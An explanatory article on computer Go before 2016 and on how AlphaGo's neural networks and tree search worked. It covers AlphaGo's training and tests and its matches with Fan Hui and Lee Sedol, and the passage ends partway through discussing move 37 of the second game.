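# AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol and how it changed the aims of game-playing AI research

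## Computer Go and the aim of beating the best human, to 2015

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the London company Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), called Lee the best Go player of the last decade.

One view is that once a program had beaten the best human, researchers turned from trying to beat people to building engines that help people understand the games. An engine is any program that plays a board game or evaluates its positions. This shift to analysis could only have happened if beating people had been the aim before. To a large extent it had been, though the reasons had more to do with artificial intelligence than with Go.

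### Stones, territory and ranks

Go comes from China and is more than 2,500 years old. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, starting with Black. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. Players may not make a move that leaves their own stones without liberties unless it captures something. A group that encloses two separate holes is therefore permanently safe, since the opponent would have to fill both at once. Another rule, ko, stops players from endlessly capturing and recapturing a single stone.

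The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one point for every empty intersection they control, called territory, and one for every stone they captured. White also receives komi, a bonus to compensate for Black moving first. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012) gives komi as 7.5 points for an even game, though it varies with regional rules.

Amateurs rise through the kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu, and then the dan grades, which count up. The difference between two amateurs' ranks is roughly the number of handicap stones the weaker player needs on the board before play begins to even the chances. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan, and Lee held the top grade. In *The Mystery of Go*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) counted about thirty grades of player, each a 2 to 1 favourite against the grade below, and used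 the number of grades to measure how much skill matters in a game.

Programmers usually prefer Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. In the standard formula, a player who is D points ahead is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on AlphaGo, equates a gap of 230 points with a 79 percent chance of winning and with roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS, an online Go server. Twice that gap gives about a 93 percent chance.

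### Why a computer cannot search the whole game

In principle, a computer could play Go perfectly without any built-in strategy by searching a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and every path continues until the game ends. A program can mark the finished games as wins or losses and work backwards, assuming that the player to move always chooses their best move. This procedure, called minimax search, gives the optimal value of every position, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there.

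The obstacle is the size of the game tree, which contains about b^d move sequences for a game that lasts d moves with b legal moves per position. Silver and colleagues take b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go, which gives roughly 10¹²³ sequences in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. In Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016), the neuroscientist Christof Koch compares these numbers with the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. Gelly and colleagues instead assume about 200 moves per turn and 300 turns for Go, which also gives a tree far too large to search in full.

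Size alone does not explain why programs took longer to beat the best humans at Go than at chess. Chess's tree of 10¹²³ sequences is also too large to search in full, but chess programs became superhuman by shrinking it. There are two ways to do this. A program can cut the depth by stopping after some number of moves and estimating who is winning instead of searching further. It can also cut the breadth by examining only some of the legal moves.

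The estimate works well in chess. A program adds up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth more than a pawn, and adjusts for their positions. Even a crude count of material is quite informative. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and computer chess expert, told The New York Times in July 1997 that at world champion level, losing a single pawn might decide the game 99 percent of the time. A program can also discard branches that involve obviously bad play and use the time saved to look further ahead.

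All stones in Go are alike, and their value depends on which groups eventually survive. A stone placed in the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later, and a player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position in return. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best known formulas for evaluating a Go position were only as accurate as a beginner. Searching many moves ahead therefore helped little, because the program still misjudged the positions it reached. Bouzy and Cazenave, who surveyed the field before the methods described below took hold, found that the standard techniques behind strong programs in other classical games were useful in Go but not enough to produce a strong program.

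### How a champion became the target

In 1965, Good expected Go to be harder to program than chess. He argued that making a computer play well requires either formalising the principles of good strategy or designing a program that learns, and that the principles of Go are "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". Experienced players often cannot explain to a beginner why one move is better than another. They call a move too bold, or too close to the enemy, and nobody had turned such judgments into numbers. Good's standard was modest: "a reasonable game of Go", as opposed to a merely legal one, which did not require beating champions.

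The higher standard came largely from chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, a purpose-built IBM computer that evaluated 200 million positions per second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match, having lost to him by 4 to 2 the year before. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, describe how human-level play in complex games became a target for researchers, and how chess had become, to some extent, a measure of both human and computer intelligence. Deep Blue's win also started an argument about whether fast calculation counted as intelligence. Go was an attractive next test for people who doubted that it did, because brute calculation did not work in Go, and the New York Times was presenting the game as that test within weeks of Kasparov's defeat. Fifteen years later Gelly and colleagues wrote that the field still awaited "a triumph analogous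 to the 1997 chess match".

A match against a champion is a practical research goal because it produces a score that outsiders can understand and compares programs with people as well as with each other. Gelly and colleagues give this as one reason for working on games. Their other main reason is that Go resembles many real problems of sequential decision, with a huge number of options and delayed consequences, so methods that succeed in Go might succeed elsewhere. Their case does not include any benefit to Go players. If the shift to analysis happened, it changed whom the work was for as well as what the programs did.

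Beating the best human is also a much weaker achievement than solving a game, which means establishing the result of perfect play. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014), Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who had worked on game programs at the University of Alberta, rate computer play as perfect only in games with up to about 10²⁰ possible positions, the size of checkers. They rate play in chess, which has about 10⁴⁵ positions, as "superhuman", meaning that programs beat everyone but nobody knows how far they are from perfect play. Full-sized Go has about 10¹⁷² positions. A well-known early solution, from 2002, covered square boards only up to 5 by 5, on which Black wins the whole board. A program that defeats every professional on the 19 by 19 board may therefore still make mistakes, including some that no human is strong enough to punish.

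### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs finally improved with a method that replaced the written evaluation formula with simulated games. To judge a position, a program plays many fast games from it to the end, called rollouts, choosing moves at random or nearly so for both sides, and counts how many each side wins. In an example from Schaeffer and his co-authors, if random continuations lead to a win 73 percent of the time after move A and only 54 percent after move B, then A looks better. The method is appealing because the end of a game is easy to judge even when the middle is not.

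Researchers had tried rollouts in Go since the early 1990s, with weak results. The decisive step was to let the rollouts guide the growth of a game tree. Rémi Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, did this in a program called Crazy Stone, which won the gold medal for Go on the small 9 by 9 board at that year's Computer Olympiad. In the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT (upper confidence bounds on trees), a rule for deciding which branch to examine next. A program using Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

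1. **Selection.** It starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree, at each point taking the one with the highest score, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position to the tree there.
3. **Rollout.** It plays a fast game from the new position to the end.
4. **Update.** It goes back along the path through the tree and adds one visit to every move on it, together with the win or loss. It then forgets the moves of the rollout itself.

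The score in the selection step has to balance two demands. The program should spend its time on moves that have done well, but a good move may have been unlucky in its first few rollouts. UCT handles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

score = W/N + C × √(ln n / N)

Here N is the number of visits to the move, W the number of those visits that ended in a win, n the number of visits to the position as a whole, and C a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has 39 wins from 60 visits (65 percent) and move B has 5 wins from 10 (50 percent). With C at 0.5, A scores about 0.79 and B about 0.84, so of these two the program tries B next, despite its worse record. Each visit to B shrinks its bonus, so if B keeps losing, the search returns to A. The resulting tree is very lopsided, with promising lines searched many moves deep and poor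 ones barely begun.

When time ran out, programs of the period usually chose the move with the most wins rather than the highest win rate, because seven wins out of ten is a higher rate than 65,000 out of 100,000 but much weaker evidence. For the same reason, AlphaGo chose the move with the most visits.

If C is large enough, the estimates from Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule are guaranteed to converge on the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, but this can take far longer than any game allows. In practice, much depends on the quality of the rollouts. Where only one exact reply saves a group, random play will usually miss it, and the program will evaluate the group as dead. Programmers responded by adding a little knowledge, such as a preference for rescuing stones under immediate threat, or a stock of small local patterns with their usual answers. But Gelly and colleagues point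 out that stronger rollouts sometimes make the whole search weaker, because a less random player repeats the same errors every time and averaging no longer cancels them out.

### How strong the programs were in 2015

The gains were large all the same. Before Monte Carlo methods the strongest programs ranked about 6 kyu on KGS, the level of a middling club player. By 2012 a program called Zen had reached 4 dan there, which put it in the top 5 percent of some 30,000 ranked players. On the 9 by 9 board Fuego, from the Alberta group, beat the 9 dan professional Zhou Junxun in an even game in 2009. On the full board, professionals still had to give the programs a start. These are some of the programs' wins:

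| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8, then 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5, then 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |

These results are a poor basis for a forecast, even though a straight line through them would reach an even game around 2017, close to the actual date. The table lists single games that the programs won, against opponents of very different strength, and both Takemiya and Ishida were in their sixties. Four stones is also a wide gap. If each stone is worth about 230 Elo points, the professional would win an even game roughly 199 times in 200. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost a five-game match without handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6 dan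 amateur, after winning the first game by a point and a half.

Progress had slowed by then too, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. Some groups had begun to train neural networks to predict experts' moves. Silver and colleagues report that the best of these networks, playing without any search, won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program of about 2 dan amateur strength. That was remarkable for a program that did not look ahead, but it was far from professional play.

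Experts did predict before the match that such a result was a decade away, but they agreed less than most accounts suggest. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still attributes the forecast to "many experts". Silver and colleagues cite three works for the claim that it was "at least a decade away". Two date from 2000 and 2002, before Monte Carlo tree search existed, and only the third, a 2014 article in Wired, comes from the period just before AlphaGo. By 2014 Schaeffer, who wrote the earliest of the three, thought it plausible that a computer would soon beat the grand masters, though he told IEEE Spectrum, "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn’t happen in my lifetime."

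## How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, as the best Go programs had for almost a decade, but its designers added neural networks to select which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions the search reached. Silver and colleagues described the October 2015 version in Nature in January 2016, six weeks before the match with Lee.

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights slightly after each example so that the network's output moves closer to the right answer. AlphaGo had two main networks, each of which took in a board position and output numbers. The policy network gave each legal move a probability of being chosen, which let the search ignore most moves and so reduced the breadth of the tree. The value network predicted who would win from a position, which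 reduced the depth.

### Imitating strong amateurs

The policy network first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, each paired with the move the player chose. The positions came from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The team set aside a million positions for testing. It also added every rotation and reflection of each position, since all eight orientations of a Go position are equivalent.

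The network receives the board as a stack of 48 grids, each 19 by 19, much as an image program receives a picture as separate grids for red, green and blue. Some grids mark the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Others record how many liberties each group has, how recently each stone was played, or how many stones a move would capture. The stack passes through 13 layers. The first processes patches of 5 by 5 points, and each of the next eleven processes 3 by 3 patches of the previous layer's output, so each combines information from a wider area of the board. The last layer turns the result into a probability for every point.

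If s is the position, a the move that the human played and p(a|s) the probability that the network gives to that move, each training step changes the weights in the direction that makes the human's move more likely:

change in weights ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ weights

Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. The network then predicted the expert's move in 57.0 percent of the test positions, compared with 44.4 percent for the best published result from another group.

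The 57.0 percent came from a larger network than the one AlphaGo used in play, with predictions averaged over all eight orientations of the board. The match network scored 55.4 percent. Without any search, the more accurate set-up beat the match network in 69 percent of games. Inside the full program it won only 5 percent, because each prediction took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions in the time allowed.

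People had built some Go knowledge into the inputs. Two of the 48 grids show whether a move starts or escapes a working ladder, a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board. Another rules out moves that fill a player's own eyes, the protected empty points inside a group. In The Economist's *Showdown* (2016), the AI researcher Miles Brundage pointed out these hand-crafted hints, which are slightly at odds with the claim by Silver and colleagues that the networks learned "purely through general-purpose" methods. The hints, together with the counts of liberties and captures, strengthened AlphaGo's play. A network of the same size that received only the stones and the order of play was just 0.7 points less accurate, but AlphaGo using that network won only 34 percent of its games against the match version.

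AlphaGo also needed a fast way to choose moves during rollouts, simulated games that may last hundreds of moves. The team trained a much simpler rollout policy, which adds up weights for small patterns of stones around the candidate move and the opponent's last move. It predicted only 24.2 percent of expert moves but took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. At that speed, one processor thread could play about 1,000 complete games per second from an empty board.

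### Learning to win instead of to imitate

Predicting a strong amateur is a different task from winning, since strong amateurs make mistakes and the network learns those too. The second stage of training therefore used self-play. A copy of the policy network, starting with the same weights, played games against earlier versions of itself. The result of each game, z, was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training rule became:

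change in weights ∝ (∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ weights) × z

This is the imitation rule with one extra factor, the result of the game. If the network won, every move it made becomes more likely, and if it lost, every move becomes less likely. This assigns credit crudely, since it also rewards blunders in won games. It works only because, over many games, good moves appear more often in wins than in losses. Training ran for 10,000 rounds of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 GPUs.

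The network trained against past versions of itself, drawn from a pool to which the program added the current version every 500 rounds. A network that plays only its latest self can learn tricks that work only against that opponent.

The self-play network won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitation network. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85 percent against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network had won 11 percent against Pachi.

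### Learning to judge a position

A natural way to judge a position would be to let this stronger network play many games from it and count the wins. At 3 milliseconds a move that is far too slow. The value network learns to predict the average result of such games in one step. In symbols, it approximates

v(s) = E[z | position s, both sides play with policy p]

where E means the average and p is the self-play network. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction v and the actual result z.

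The network overfitted when it was trained on the KGS games, which were the obvious training data because their winners were known. It memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, so its mean squared error fell to 0.19 on the positions it had trained on but never got below 0.37 on new ones.

This happened because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The data contained about 30 million positions, but they came from 160,000 games and so had only 160,000 separate results. A network can fit such data by memorising who won each game. Move prediction suffers less from this problem because the right answer changes with every position.

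The remedy was to make 30 million new games and take one position from each. The program produced each game in this way:

1. It picked a number U at random between 1 and 450.
2. The imitation network played the first U − 1 moves for both sides.
3. The program played move U at random from all the legal moves.
4. The self-play network played the rest of the game for both sides.
5. The program stored the position just after the random move, together with the final result, and threw the rest of the game away.

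Because of the imitation network and the random move, the value network also trains on positions that good players would rarely reach. The self-play network makes all the later moves, so the game's result is a fair sample of the quantity the value network must learn. The errors were now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so little overfitting remained.

The value network gave AlphaGo the evaluation formula that earlier Go programmers had been unable to write by hand. Silver and colleagues compared it with rollouts on positions from expert games, averaging 100 rollouts for each position. The value network was more accurate than the fast rollouts at every stage of the game, and nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the self-play network, with 15,000 times less computation.

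The number it produces estimates only who would win if the self-play network played both sides with a komi of 7.5, and that network is not a perfect player. Wins by half a point and by thirty points both count as +1, so maximising the number does not favour larger wins. Players noticed the effect. Andy Okun, reporting for the American Go E-Journal in May 2017, mentions AlphaGo's tendency to play slow moves when ahead. Someone trying to learn from AlphaGo's moves would have to allow for that.

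### Combining the networks with search

AlphaGo's search tree stores three main numbers for every move a from a position s:

- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of visits the move has had.
- Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions that the search reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

A value of 0 means an even game. AlphaGo resigned when the highest Q among its possible moves fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10 percent chance of winning.

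Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u is a bonus that encourages the search to try moves it has neglected:

u(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum under the root counts the visits to all moves b from the position, and c is a constant, which the team set to 5. To see how the bonus works, it helps to drop the constant and the root and use u = P / (1 + N). Suppose the search has to choose between two moves:

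| | Q | P | N | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.52 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.40 / 10 = 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Move B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 / 2 = 0.10 | 0.60 |

The search chooses B because B has had only one visit, even though A has the better average and the policy network gives A twice the probability. If two more visits leave B's average at 0.50, its bonus falls to 0.05 and its total to 0.55, and the search returns to A. With the full formula, and assuming these ten visits are the only ones, the bonuses are much larger, about 0.63 for A and 1.58 for B. Early in a search, the policy network's probabilities and the visit counts matter more than Q. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and Q becomes the main factor.

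Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search gives every unvisited move the same bonus, so it has to try all of them. In AlphaGo, a move to which the policy network assigns a low probability starts with a small bonus, and the search may not try it for a long time. This saves a lot of work when there are 250 legal moves. It also means that AlphaGo can miss a strong move if the policy network puts the probability of an expert playing it near zero.

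When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives its prediction v, and a single fast rollout to the end of the game gives a result z of +1 or −1. The program mixes the two:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

With λ at 0.5, the value network's prediction and the rollout's result count equally. If the value network predicts 0.6, an 80 percent chance of winning, but the rollout ends in a loss, the evaluation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2. One unlucky rollout makes a good position look slightly bad, but it has little effect on Q, which averages the evaluations from every simulation that passed through the move, so luck evens out over thousands of rollouts. The program then updates N and Q for every move on the path and starts the next simulation.

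At the end of a search, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most, but if another move has a higher estimated value (Q), it searches longer before choosing. After each move, it keeps the part of the search tree that is still relevant, and it continues searching while the opponent thinks.

Much of the engineering dealt with the slowness of the neural networks. CPUs ran the tree search and the rollouts while GPUs evaluated positions in parallel, and the search continued without waiting for the results. A new position joined the tree only after about 40 simulations had passed through the move leading to it. The program adjusted this threshold to keep the GPUs busy without overloading them. Until the policy network returned its move probabilities for a new position, a faster but cruder policy supplied temporary ones. To keep simultaneous simulations from all following the same path, the program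 temporarily counted three extra losses against each move that a simulation was exploring.

The probabilities P came from the imitation network because it worked better in the search, even though the self-play network beat it in more than 80 percent of games. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because human experts between them choose a range of promising moves, whereas self-play trains a network to concentrate on the single best one. This explanation fits the purpose of P, which is to give the search good candidates to evaluate. If a network puts nearly all its probability on one move and is wrong, the search takes a long time to find the alternative. The self-play network was still useful for judging positions, and a value network trained on its games did better than one trained on the imitation network's games.

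The search also leaves a record that a person can read. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, Silver and colleagues published the value network's estimate for the leading moves, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations each move received, and the line of play AlphaGo expected. Fan did not play the reply AlphaGo had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred it to his own. AlphaGo's designers built it to win, but the numbers it used to choose a move were already most of what a player would want from an analysis engine.

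### Tests against other programs

The team ran AlphaGo on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and tested it in a tournament against five other programs, including Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi. Each program had five seconds per move. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. A larger version, running on many machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, won all its games against the other programs and 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version.

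Because nearly perfect scores are a poor measure of the gap in strength, AlphaGo also gave three of the programs four handicap stones. It still won 77 percent of games against Crazy Stone, 86 percent against Zen and 99 percent against Pachi. The handicap was slightly smaller than a normal four-stone handicap because AlphaGo, playing White, kept the 7.5 points of komi that White normally gives up. Its value network had learned only with that komi. Under those rules, four stones are worth three free moves, though Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a post for general readers, calls them "4 free moves".

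The most informative test was to run AlphaGo with parts removed. The ratings below are for the single-machine version. When the policy network was removed, the search used the cruder probabilities that normally served as placeholders.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
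| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Every version of AlphaGo with two of its three parts was stronger than Crazy Stone, the best rival program, which was rated 1,929. Every version with only one part was weaker. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points, so choosing which moves to consider mattered at least as much as evaluating the positions they led to.

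In 2015, AlphaGo played better without the value network, its most novel part, than it did without rollouts. The full program won at least 95 percent of its games against each of these reduced versions, which suggests that the two methods of evaluating positions are prone to different errors. The value network approximates the outcome of strong play, while a rollout plays weaker moves to the end of the game and scores the final position exactly.

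Hardware accounts for a good deal of AlphaGo's margin over other Go programs, but AlphaGo would have been the strongest even without better hardware. Brundage told The Economist that AlphaGo won at least partly because of its hardware. None of the rival programs used GPUs. In the team's own tests, with one GPU instead of eight and two seconds per move, AlphaGo's rating dropped to 2,181, which is still about 250 points above Crazy Stone's. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many ordinary processors, added only 250 points.

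### The match against Fan Hui

Fan Hui was a 2 dan professional who had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. He played the distributed version of AlphaGo from 5 to 9 October 2015, on even terms with a komi of 7.5. Each day he played a formal game, with an hour per player and then three periods of 30 seconds, and an informal game with only the 30-second periods. Fan chose the time limits, and the two sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

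AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2½ points and the others when Fan resigned. No program had previously beaten a professional in an even game on the full board. According to Fortune (2016), Fan went easy on the program in the first round and played more fiercely once he started losing.

However, Fan won two of the five informal games, on the first day and the last. AlphaGo therefore won 8–2 over the ten games. That is a convincing score, but it suggests that a 2 dan professional could sometimes beat AlphaGo, at least when both sides had to play quickly.

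Those ten games also linked AlphaGo's rating to a human scale. Ratings from a tournament between programs only show how strong the programs are relative to each other, so the team fixed Fan's rating at its published value of 2,908 and added his ten games to the tournament results. This put distributed AlphaGo at 3,140, about 230 points above him, which is roughly what a score of 8–2 implies. Ten games are weak evidence for such an estimate, and the shorter time limits in half of them make it less reliable still. Silver and colleagues nevertheless wrote that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players". Fan was a long way below that level, so beating him could not show that AlphaGo had reached it.

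### The version that played Lee Sedol

DeepMind had five months between the two matches and used them to improve the program. It first described the result in October 2017, in a paper about a later program, AlphaGo Zero. There Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, call the version of October 2015 AlphaGo Fan and the version of March 2016 AlphaGo Lee. The two were similar in most respects. They list these differences:

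- **Training of the value network.** AlphaGo Fan's value network learned from games that the self-play policy network finished without any search. AlphaGo Lee's learned from fast games that the whole program played against itself, search included. The team repeated this several times.
- **Size of the networks.** The policy and value networks had 256 filters in each of 12 layers, where the match version in 2015 had 192, and they trained for longer.
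- **Chips.** The networks ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google had designed for machine learning, instead of on GPUs.

The change to the value network probably mattered most for what came later, because it let the program improve on its own results. A program with search plays better than its policy network alone, so its games show more accurately who should win from a position. A value network trained on those games makes the search stronger, and the stronger search can then produce better games for training the next value network.

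The training data required so many of those games that the program had to play them quickly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) report in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* that it spent very little time on each move, for example a quarter of a second. Settings that worked at normal speed worked poorly at this speed, and retuning the fast players gained between 129 and 300 Elo points in each of four key versions.

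The same team tuned the settings for match play, such as the exploration constant c and the weight λ. It first tested one setting at a time. Each value took 1,000 games and 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs to test, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. The settings also affected each other, so tuning them separately could not find the best combination. The team then used Bayesian optimisation, which tests far fewer combinations. It fits a statistical model to the win rates measured so far and their uncertainty, then uses the model to pick the combination with the greatest expected improvement. Each test then needed only 50 games.

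In two rounds of tuning before the Lee match, the tuned program won 63.2 and 64.4 percent of games against the untuned version, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. Chen and colleagues also optimised how AlphaGo spent its time under the match rules, which gave each player two hours and then three periods of 60 seconds. With the best schedule, which used the most time around move 150, AlphaGo won 66.5 percent of games against a version that always took 30 seconds per move. These gains in strength were measured against near copies of the same program, so it is unclear how much of them would carry over to a human opponent.

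As development went on, tuning also gave the value network more and more weight relative to rollouts in judging positions, and DeepMind eventually dropped rollouts altogether. When the team let the weight vary during the game, the value network counted for more in the opening, where it was more accurate, and rollouts counted for more near the end, where little of the game was left to simulate.

Press reports of the hardware AlphaGo used against Lee differ from each other and from DeepMind's account. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, while The Economist gave 1,920 and 280. Both pairs of figures appear in the Nature paper, but neither describes AlphaGo Lee. The first is for the machine that beat Fan, and the second is for the largest set-up the team tested in 2015, which was only 28 Elo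 points stronger. At the time of the Lee match, Google had not yet announced its TPUs. Two months later, Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, revealed that they had powered AlphaGo in Seoul, and the 2017 paper gives the number as 48.

A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts the power rating of AlphaGo Lee's chips at about a quarter of AlphaGo Fan's, so DeepMind did not beat Lee by adding more machines. AlphaGo also searched selectively. In a May 2017 talk that Okun reported, David Silver, the project's lead researcher, said that AlphaGo Lee examined about 100,000 moves per second and looked up to 50 moves ahead. Deep Blue had examined at least a thousand times as many positions per second.

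DeepMind later rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan at 3,144. With that 595-point gap, AlphaGo Lee should win about 97 percent of games between them. Silver put the difference at three handicap stones but cautioned that a handicap between programs may not equal the same handicap between people. When Lee accepted the challenge in January 2016, he told Google, "I am confident that I can win." The games DeepMind had published by then were played by AlphaGo Fan, the weaker version.

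## The match against Lee Sedol, March 2016

Lee was 33 when he played AlphaGo. He had turned professional at 12 and won 18 international titles. China's Ke Jie led the world rankings by then, but opponents still feared Lee because he could complicate a position and find moves that nobody else had seen.

### Expectations and rules

According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, Lee reviewed the games against Fan Hui, found inaccuracies and some timid choices, and wondered only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Most experts favoured him too. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, a reprint from Nature, collected predictions in January 2016. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had thought in 2014 that a computer might soon beat the grand masters, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without experience and expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional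 player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. Before AlphaGo had beaten a top player, she and Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan match, already expected players to use such programs one day to find mistakes in their own games.

The match consisted of five even games under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, and the two sides agreed to play all five whatever the score. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second byo-yomi periods. A player lost a period only by taking more than 60 seconds over a move. The winner's prize was $1 million, which DeepMind promised to charities and Go organisations if AlphaGo won. Lee received $150,000 for taking part and $20,000 more for the game he won. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and 6 dan amateur, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. According to a post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol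 vs. Google DeepMind*, one of the developers said during the broadcast of the second game that the same version would play the whole match.

| Game | Date | Black | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 280 |

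Every game ended in a resignation.

### Game one

Lee chose an unusual seventh move, apparently to test how AlphaGo would cope outside familiar openings. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo soon cut Lee's stones apart and started a fight, which surprised people who remembered its cautious play against Fan. Lee thought for more than ten minutes after AlphaGo played move 102, deep on the right side of the board. Ormerod thought Lee lost the game with move 129. Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock.

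Commentators had considered Lee comfortable for much of the game. Go Magic reports that modern engines put AlphaGo ahead from very early on, so the commentators were probably wrong about who was winning. Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan professional who commentated in English, quickly adjusted his expectations. "It's happened once, it's probably going to happen again now," he said, according to the Future of Life Institute.

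### Game two and move 37

In the second game Lee played more safely. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9 dan, thought Lee had tried to unsettle AlphaGo the day before, failed, and decided to do the opposite. Near the end of the first hour AlphaGo, playing Black, played move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, one line farther from the edge of the board. It presses the enemy stone toward the edge, so the attacker gains influence over the centre and the defender gains territory along the side. Players usually accept this trade against a stone on the third line, where the defender gains little territory. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's move seemed to offer him an extra row of territory in exchange for influence of doubtful value.

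Professionals objected for that reason. Hassabis recalls that commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and according to a secondhand report in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at a shoulder hit in this game. Redmond called the move creative and unique. Fan Hui, watching in Seoul, said, "It's not a human move", and then kept repeating that it was beautiful. Lee took unusually long to reply.

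The move was valuable because it linked distant black positions and supported several weak groups at once. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, pointed out in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that Lee did not take the territory on offer below the stone but felt he had to defend above it. Late in the game, AlphaGo forced his stones back two rows on that side.

After the match, Google wrote that, "based on our data", a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move, and this figure made the move famous. Some later papers give other figures, but this one comes from DeepMind, and only DeepMind could read the number from its own network. It is the probability that the policy network gave the move. Since that network imitates strong amateurs, the figure does not measure how likely a top professional was to play there. The probability is still very low, since a player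 choosing at random among the 325 empty points would have picked that one about thirty times as often.

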